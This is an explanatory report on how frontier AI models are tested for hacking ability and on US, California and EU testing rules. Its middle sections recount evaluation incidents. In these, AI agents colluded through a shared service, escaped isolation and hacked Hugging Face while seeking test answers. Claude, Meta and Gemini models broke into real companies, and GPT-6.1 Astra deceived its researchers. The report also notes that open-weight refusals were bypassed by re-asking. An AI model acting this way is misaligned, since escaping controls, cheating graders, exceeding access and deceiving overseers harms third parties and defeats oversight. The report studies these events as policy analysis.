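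UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a later experiment that measured the same effect in hours of human work. The researchers estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When they raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

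The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models from the past year, the time horizon rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. A tester who keeps the old limit for comparison will therefore underestimate both the latest model's ability and the rate of improvement.

Token limits affect the longest tasks most, because an agent generally needs more computing for work that takes a person longer. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that two leading models could complete three-hour hacking tasks half the time. Lyptus allowed two million tokens, so the models could probably manage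 longer tasks with a larger budget.

Giving a model more tokens doesn't always help it solve more tasks. In tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. But a much higher token limit would have improved its success rate very little, perhaps because it was using tokens without making progress.

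A model may also seem to stop improving because it has hit the test's limit on turns or time, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending helped some models on Cybench far more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly improved, but the researchers had capped its spending so low that the result doesn't show whether more spending would have helped.

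Hacking performance is especially sensitive to the token budget because a model can try an exploit, see whether it works and correct its mistakes. But UK AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, which tests health answers. Low token limits are therefore a much bigger problem for hacking tests than for this test of harm to people.

Attackers can choose their own budget. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had AI agents build more than 40 exploits in six scenarios. He concluded that the number of tokens a group can use may soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An attack that costs $10 per attempt and works only 5% of the time would cost $200 per success,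 which many criminals could afford.

Failed attempts may hurt an attacker more in the real world, where they can alert the victim, than in UK AISI's simulated networks, which have no defenders. A model's score on such a test is a lower bound on what it could do with more resources in the same conditions, but it may succeed less often against a well-defended company.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test on several models to measure their maximum hacking ability. It had reduced their safeguards for this purpose and did not allow them internet access. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, found flaws that let them reach the internet, and went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

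The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other public services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

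The hardest tasks were a large part of the cause of the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during it, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but expected the grader to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this at the time, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

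OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models' misaligned behaviour and its own safeguards. It already monitored the chain of thought in many other settings, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not realise how serious it was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI security alert led OpenAI to investigate.

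The incident also shows a weakness in testing agents one at a time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found clear limits in Sol's ability to attack hardened targets and to stay coherent over long tasks. Another OpenAI model of similar scale did most of the work in the July incident, so the two results are not directly comparable. But agents that shared discoveries and computing power could do much more than one agent alone.

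### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth incident in September. In all four, Claude models were solving capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

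| Model | What it affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
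| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In experiments with Mythos 5, clearer signs that the targets were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation.

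These break-ins were easy to miss. Anthropic found the January 2026 incident with Opus 4.6 only in August, and its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had not included it. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Irregular had mistakenly given a Meta model internet access while testing its hacking ability. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the company's internal environment. Meta confirmed the break-in but had not determined its cause beyond the configuration mistake. It promised a full account once it had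 all the facts, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

Google's models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during an Irregular test. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incident to a configuration mistake by Google's testing partner. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and decided they did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). It confirmed them in September after a newspaper report.

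Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, rather than a sophisticated escape. A single evaluator's mistake can therefore affect several developers. UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5, described earlier, had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

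### Harm before launch

A test in the last weeks before launch comes too late to prevent harm during training or earlier tests. The OpenAI model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never planned to release, so a rule that applied only before public launch would not have covered it. Its agents had also started misusing the internal service during training in May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

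METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025. METR warned that before a model's public release, someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before giving many employees access to a model, and that they monitor internal use. It still considered testing before launch necessary because such testing can prevent misuse by customers.

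Arguably, the incidents were failures of containment and had little to do with when the tests were run. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and the same may be true at Meta and Google. At OpenAI, however, the models broke through isolation that the company had tested, so an earlier test would also have needed better containment and monitoring.

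Measuring hacking ability well also conflicts with keeping the test safe. Testers get a better estimate if they remove safeguards, set very hard tasks and let the model work for a long time. OpenAI found that impossible tasks and very high reasoning effort both contributed to the Hugging Face incident. ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, but a test under those conditions would no longer measure what an attacker could get from a model without safeguards. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the developers had not monitored such tests in real time. Her criticism seems fair, given how much freedom the tests require.

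### Open-weight models and the value of safeguards

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep improving the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. It loses this control once it publishes the files of an open-weight model, because anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing before release is therefore the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous ability in an open-weight model from spreading.

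Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by about six to seven months in hacking ability. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by March or April 2027.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag at four to seven months for models from earlier in 2026. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 estimates by UK AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so they don't establish whether the gap has widened since. UK AISI cautions that its result can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

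Refusals gave little protection in the open-weight models that outsiders tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks for safety tests and security work, a short time given that nobody can reverse the release.

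Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At the prices UK AISI used, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the main simulated attack, and many cheap attempts may not make up for a missing skill. But attackers could afford to run it many times on tasks within its ability.

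Despite these advances, safeguards on a closed model can keep its newest abilities from most attackers for about half a year, if the safeguards hold. That time is valuable if software makers use it to find and fix flaws. Uren (2026), writing in a security newsletter, therefore goes too far in arguing that the advances make the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot.

### Do defenders gain as much?

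People who favour open-weight models reply that defenders can use them too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere." His company had already begun using open models to contain and investigate the July attack when OpenAI's team made contact. The blogger Simon Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Closed models often refuse defenders' requests, which supports that view, especially for small organisations that can't get approval for a less restricted version.

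But defenders often need more time than attackers, so equal access doesn't give both sides an equal chance. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A defender with the same model could find flaws faster, but would still have to write each fix, test it and get it onto people's computers.

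More computing power may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate*, higher spending raised success on Cybench's hacking puzzles but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work. That is only one defensive test, and better tools might change the result.

Defenders probably gain most when they get a new ability before attackers do. A developer can give them that head start by keeping a model closed and granting security teams special access, whereas an open-weight release gives both sides the model on the same day. A hospital or small software project without special access gets no head start, so it may be better off with an open-weight model than with a closed one that refuses to help.

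## Who can require testing or block a release?

No US federal law requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before release, and no federal agency has general power to stop a launch because of a bad test result. The federal government relies on agreements with companies, although in June 2026 it used export controls against two models. California requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The European Union has the strongest rules. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them and can fine developers that don't.

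| Arrangement | Who it covers | Risks | Time for testing | Binding? | Publication | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements, May 2026 | Five US developers | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | No published minimum | No | CAISSI has stopped publishing reports | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models above a secret threshold | Hacking | Up to 30 days | Only the label | Benchmark classified, framework withheld | None |
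| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control | None set | "Morally" | Reports go to the company's board | Only the company's own |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models | Catastrophic risks | None set | Yes | Summaries, by launch day | None |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The most capable models on the EU market | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and others | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | The Act is, the Code is not | Report to regulator, sometimes a public summary | The regulator can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

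### The agreements with CAISSI

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and testers can work in classified facilities.

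This access is better than many private testers get. But NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a launch. It describes the results as a basis for "voluntary product improvements".

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as all the major American frontier developers. That leaves out Meta, which had released Muse Spark a month earlier. Tom's Hardware also notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could presumably close it or change its work without a vote in Congress.

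### The executive order and the secret framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It sets out a process with three steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
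2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, for example, strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the order. The period comes before release to trusted partners, and the public launch may be later, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release.

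An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. That doesn't show whether 30 days is long enough to test a model.

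Developers can't refuse the label, although they can refuse access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA decides on the label using a classified test that companies can't see or contest. Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they don't have to.

The label has no direct legal consequence for a launch. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client advice *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates. Companies that stay out may still be at a disadvantage. WilmerHale expects that the voluntary terms may become conditions for government contracts. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, suggests in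 *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that companies that take part early could influence the choice of trusted partners and gain credibility with national security agencies.

The order gave officials until 1 August to work out the details. On 4 August they presented a framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it, but the government would not publish which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

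### The models that the government took off the market

Officials have already used export controls, which don't require a company's consent, to restrict AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to foreign countries or foreign nationals, so they are a serious obstacle for an online product used worldwide.

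The order's promise of no mandatory licensing is therefore less reassuring to developers than it looks, because the government removed the two models without a licensing system. Other companies have presumably noticed. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Both may have cooperated willingly, but neither could be sure what would happen if it refused.

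*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. If this is right, the United States has a licensing system without published criteria or a right of appeal. However, there is little public evidence for this description, and export controls are poorly suited to enforcing test results because officials designed them to control trade.

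### The September accord

Six companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
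- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord's first layer covers training as well as release, so the accord is broader than the June order. It would apply even to an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

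An audit of a company's controls is different from a test of its model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its own procedures without asking whether those procedures omit an important danger.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that self-policing deserves so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

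Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire their external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline will be an early test of the accord, because outsiders can at least check whether each company has named an auditor.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI needs enough staff and independence to use the access companies give it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. Tom's Hardware names him as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and cites a report that White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre.

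Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

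Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think CAISI, a small centre, could gain influence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. Both could happen, and outsiders are now less likely to notice if the findings change because CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports. In August, members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped.

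### California and Congress

California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

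A developer can therefore comply without using any outside evaluators, as long as it discloses this. It may publish the summary on launch day, when it is too late for anyone to object before the release. Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, such as a missing report or a false statement, but officials can't stop a release because a model is too dangerous.

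The law also covers some risks before launch by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has been slow to act on AI in general. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

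Three newer proposals would create binding rules without overriding stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who would test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before each release of an advanced model |
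| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Testing before internal use as well as public release, and developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISSI limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. It also has a Republican co-sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. If record-setting models keep arriving every 44 days, as they did in the year to June 2026, about 12 more would appear in those 18 months.

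### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The Act does not specify how to run an evaluation. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

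Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

Under the European Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, gives the same figure in its voluntary standard, AEF-1. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, close to the 30 days in the American order, but the Code's figure is a minimum for typical cases and the order's is a maximum. The Code also allows shorter tests, because the right length depends on the risk and the method.

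The 28-day period is longer than two of the three gaps between OpenAI's main releases in autumn 2026. A developer can still release models that often by testing several at once, but outside testers would need enough people to do the same.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception is sensible for minor updates if developers make the comparison honestly. The second could become common if the number of models grows faster than the number of qualified evaluators.

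The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. They send the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, and it can act if it finds a problem. That may be soon enough for a dangerous chatbot, but recalling an open-weight model can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

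### Harms to people and open-weight models

American government testing mostly does not cover harms to people. CAISI focuses on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and the June order's benchmark covers only hacking. Neither would have required a test for emotional reliance before GPT-5's release, or for sexualised edits of photographs before Grok offered them.

SB 53 doesn't fill this gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides in separate conversations would not meet that definition. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It regulates the service people use and doesn't require testing before a new model is released.

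The EU Code comes closer, since signatories must assess harmful manipulation, but they assess it as a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects on society. A developer might reasonably conclude that bad advice to a small group of vulnerable users is too limited to count. For many harms to individuals, the main legal pressure still comes from lawsuits and investigations after someone has been hurt.

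There may be a good reason for the American emphasis on national security. Government agencies have secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no company can match, but they have no such advantage in judging whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonely. That is an argument for having a different body, such as a health regulator, assess such harms, but none of the American arrangements in the table assigns the task to one.

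As written, most of these rules cover open-weight models. The June order makes no exception for them, and SB 53 applies according to size and revenue, whether or not a developer publishes the model's files. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

In practice, coverage depends mostly on who made the model. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have signed neither the September accord nor agreements with CAISSI. CAISSI can test such a model only after release, as it did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The NSA could label it a covered frontier model, which would warn defenders but wouldn't give the government early access. EU law applies to foreign developers if they offer a model in Europe, though the EU may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business there.

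### Who pays and admits the testers

A rule that requires outside testing is useful only if the testers are independent enough to displease the developer. Outside organisations ran only about 166 of the 519 evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced, a little over two per system card. The same few organisations appear repeatedly in different developers' cards. Their funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

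If one large funder changed its priorities, several testers could lose funding at once. The study could trace only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the real network may be broader. An internal evaluation can be good, but readers of the system card usually can't check it.

Outside testers depend on developers for permission to use unreleased models, as well as for money. Even UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Of the testers discussed here, only the European Commission has a legal right to demand access; UK AISI and CAISI do not.

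A government tester can have a conflict of interest too. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and AI expertise, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation would leave the final decision with the government.

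This would be an improvement, though the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government that funds them. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

### Should the rules be voluntary and secret?

There is a good case for keeping the questions in a hacking benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and attackers could use any flaws the questions describe. A secret threshold is harder to justify, but it stops a developer from tuning a model to score just below it.

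These arguments don't apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish who takes part, how long each review lasts, how a company can challenge a decision and what makes an organisation a trusted partner without revealing any test questions. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish at least the criteria for trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that such an important technology shouldn't be regulated through secret, voluntary rules. Fortune reports that smaller AI companies are also unhappy with the secrecy. They may one day build a covered model without having seen the rules.

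The main arguments for voluntary testing are speed and cooperation. The government wrote its framework in about two months, whereas the SAFE AI Act would need 18 months after passage to put most of its measures in place. NIST says it drafted the CAISI agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with changes in AI. Companies may also share more with a partner than with a regulator that can punish them, and they have already handed over models without safeguards. Supporters add that long compulsory reviews could help Chinese competitors and delay tools that defenders need.

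The centre has done well to complete more than 40 evaluations on $10 million a year. But voluntary testing puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that waits 30 days for government testing can lose customers to one that doesn't. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only regulation, legal liability and a change in the AI race will reduce the risks. A binding minimum would at least make every company wait equally long.

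Voluntary arrangements are also weakest when a test goes badly. If the NSA's benchmark showed that a new model could hack into banks and the developer still wanted to release it, the June order would give officials no power to block the release. They would have to persuade the company or use export controls again.

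## What have developers done when testing could not keep up?

When tests are late or go badly, the developer usually decides for itself whether to delay release. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a safety report ready. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, and both began giving some outside testers earlier access.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company called the model experimental, but people with free accounts could use it within days. The card was short and gave little detail about tests for dangerous abilities.

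OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that it would not write one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. A missing report therefore doesn't prove that a developer skipped the tests, but until xAI published the card, the public had only Hendrycks's statement as evidence that the company had run them.

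The three companies later published safety documents more promptly. Google published a model card and a separate report on dangerous abilities for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it came out, and xAI released Grok 4.1 with a model card that same month. OpenAI now publishes safety documents even for updates to its smallest models. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that published its risk summary three weeks after launching a frontier model could face a penalty. But OpenAI's reason for not publishing a safety document for GPT-4.1 might still be valid under the law, which covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing.

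### The delays of 2026

The delays of 2026 affected models at different stages. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Step | Trigger | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | 27 days until release | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
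| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | Two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | More monitoring during training |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later | A different flagship came out |
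| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse below its standard | No figure given | Some launches moved back |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model | Unfinished testing and controls | No figure given | Stronger monitoring of staff use |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | A higher standard for alignment and security | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time for work on both |

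Amodei announced or confirmed all three Anthropic steps on 30 November, so some of them may have begun earlier.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was also still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and a significant number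 of jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

We can't tell how much later OpenAI released Astra than it had planned. The extra weeks did little for at least one outside tester. On 7 August, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model, but Apollo Research still got only three days with it.

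OpenAI handled harms to people differently. On 18 August, the day it described these pauses, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, whose parental alerts failed in outside tests. That month it also released the GPT-5.6 update that had scored worse on self-harm with simulated users. Neither problem counts towards a High or Critical rating, so OpenAI had no reason under the framework to wait.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

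OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made those faults more dangerous.

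In this case testing kept up, and OpenAI stopped a launch because of a bad result. But OpenAI alone made that decision, and outsiders can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" how far short the model fell.

OpenAI's schedule barely slowed, with smaller releases in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Frequent releases may make it easier to cancel one, because a company with another flagship only weeks away loses less by dropping a bad version than a company that launches one model a year. But staff then have little time to find out why the cancelled model misbehaved before they finish its successor.

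### Anthropic's delays and the six weeks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). News reports disagreed about what he had delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay in releasing Anthropic's newest model, while Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes a delay in pretraining a future one.

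Amodei's own words support Lotz. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic delayed "the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". He says that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's files better against theft and improve the quality of its alignment, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. If Anthropic is not satisfied by January, it may wait longer.

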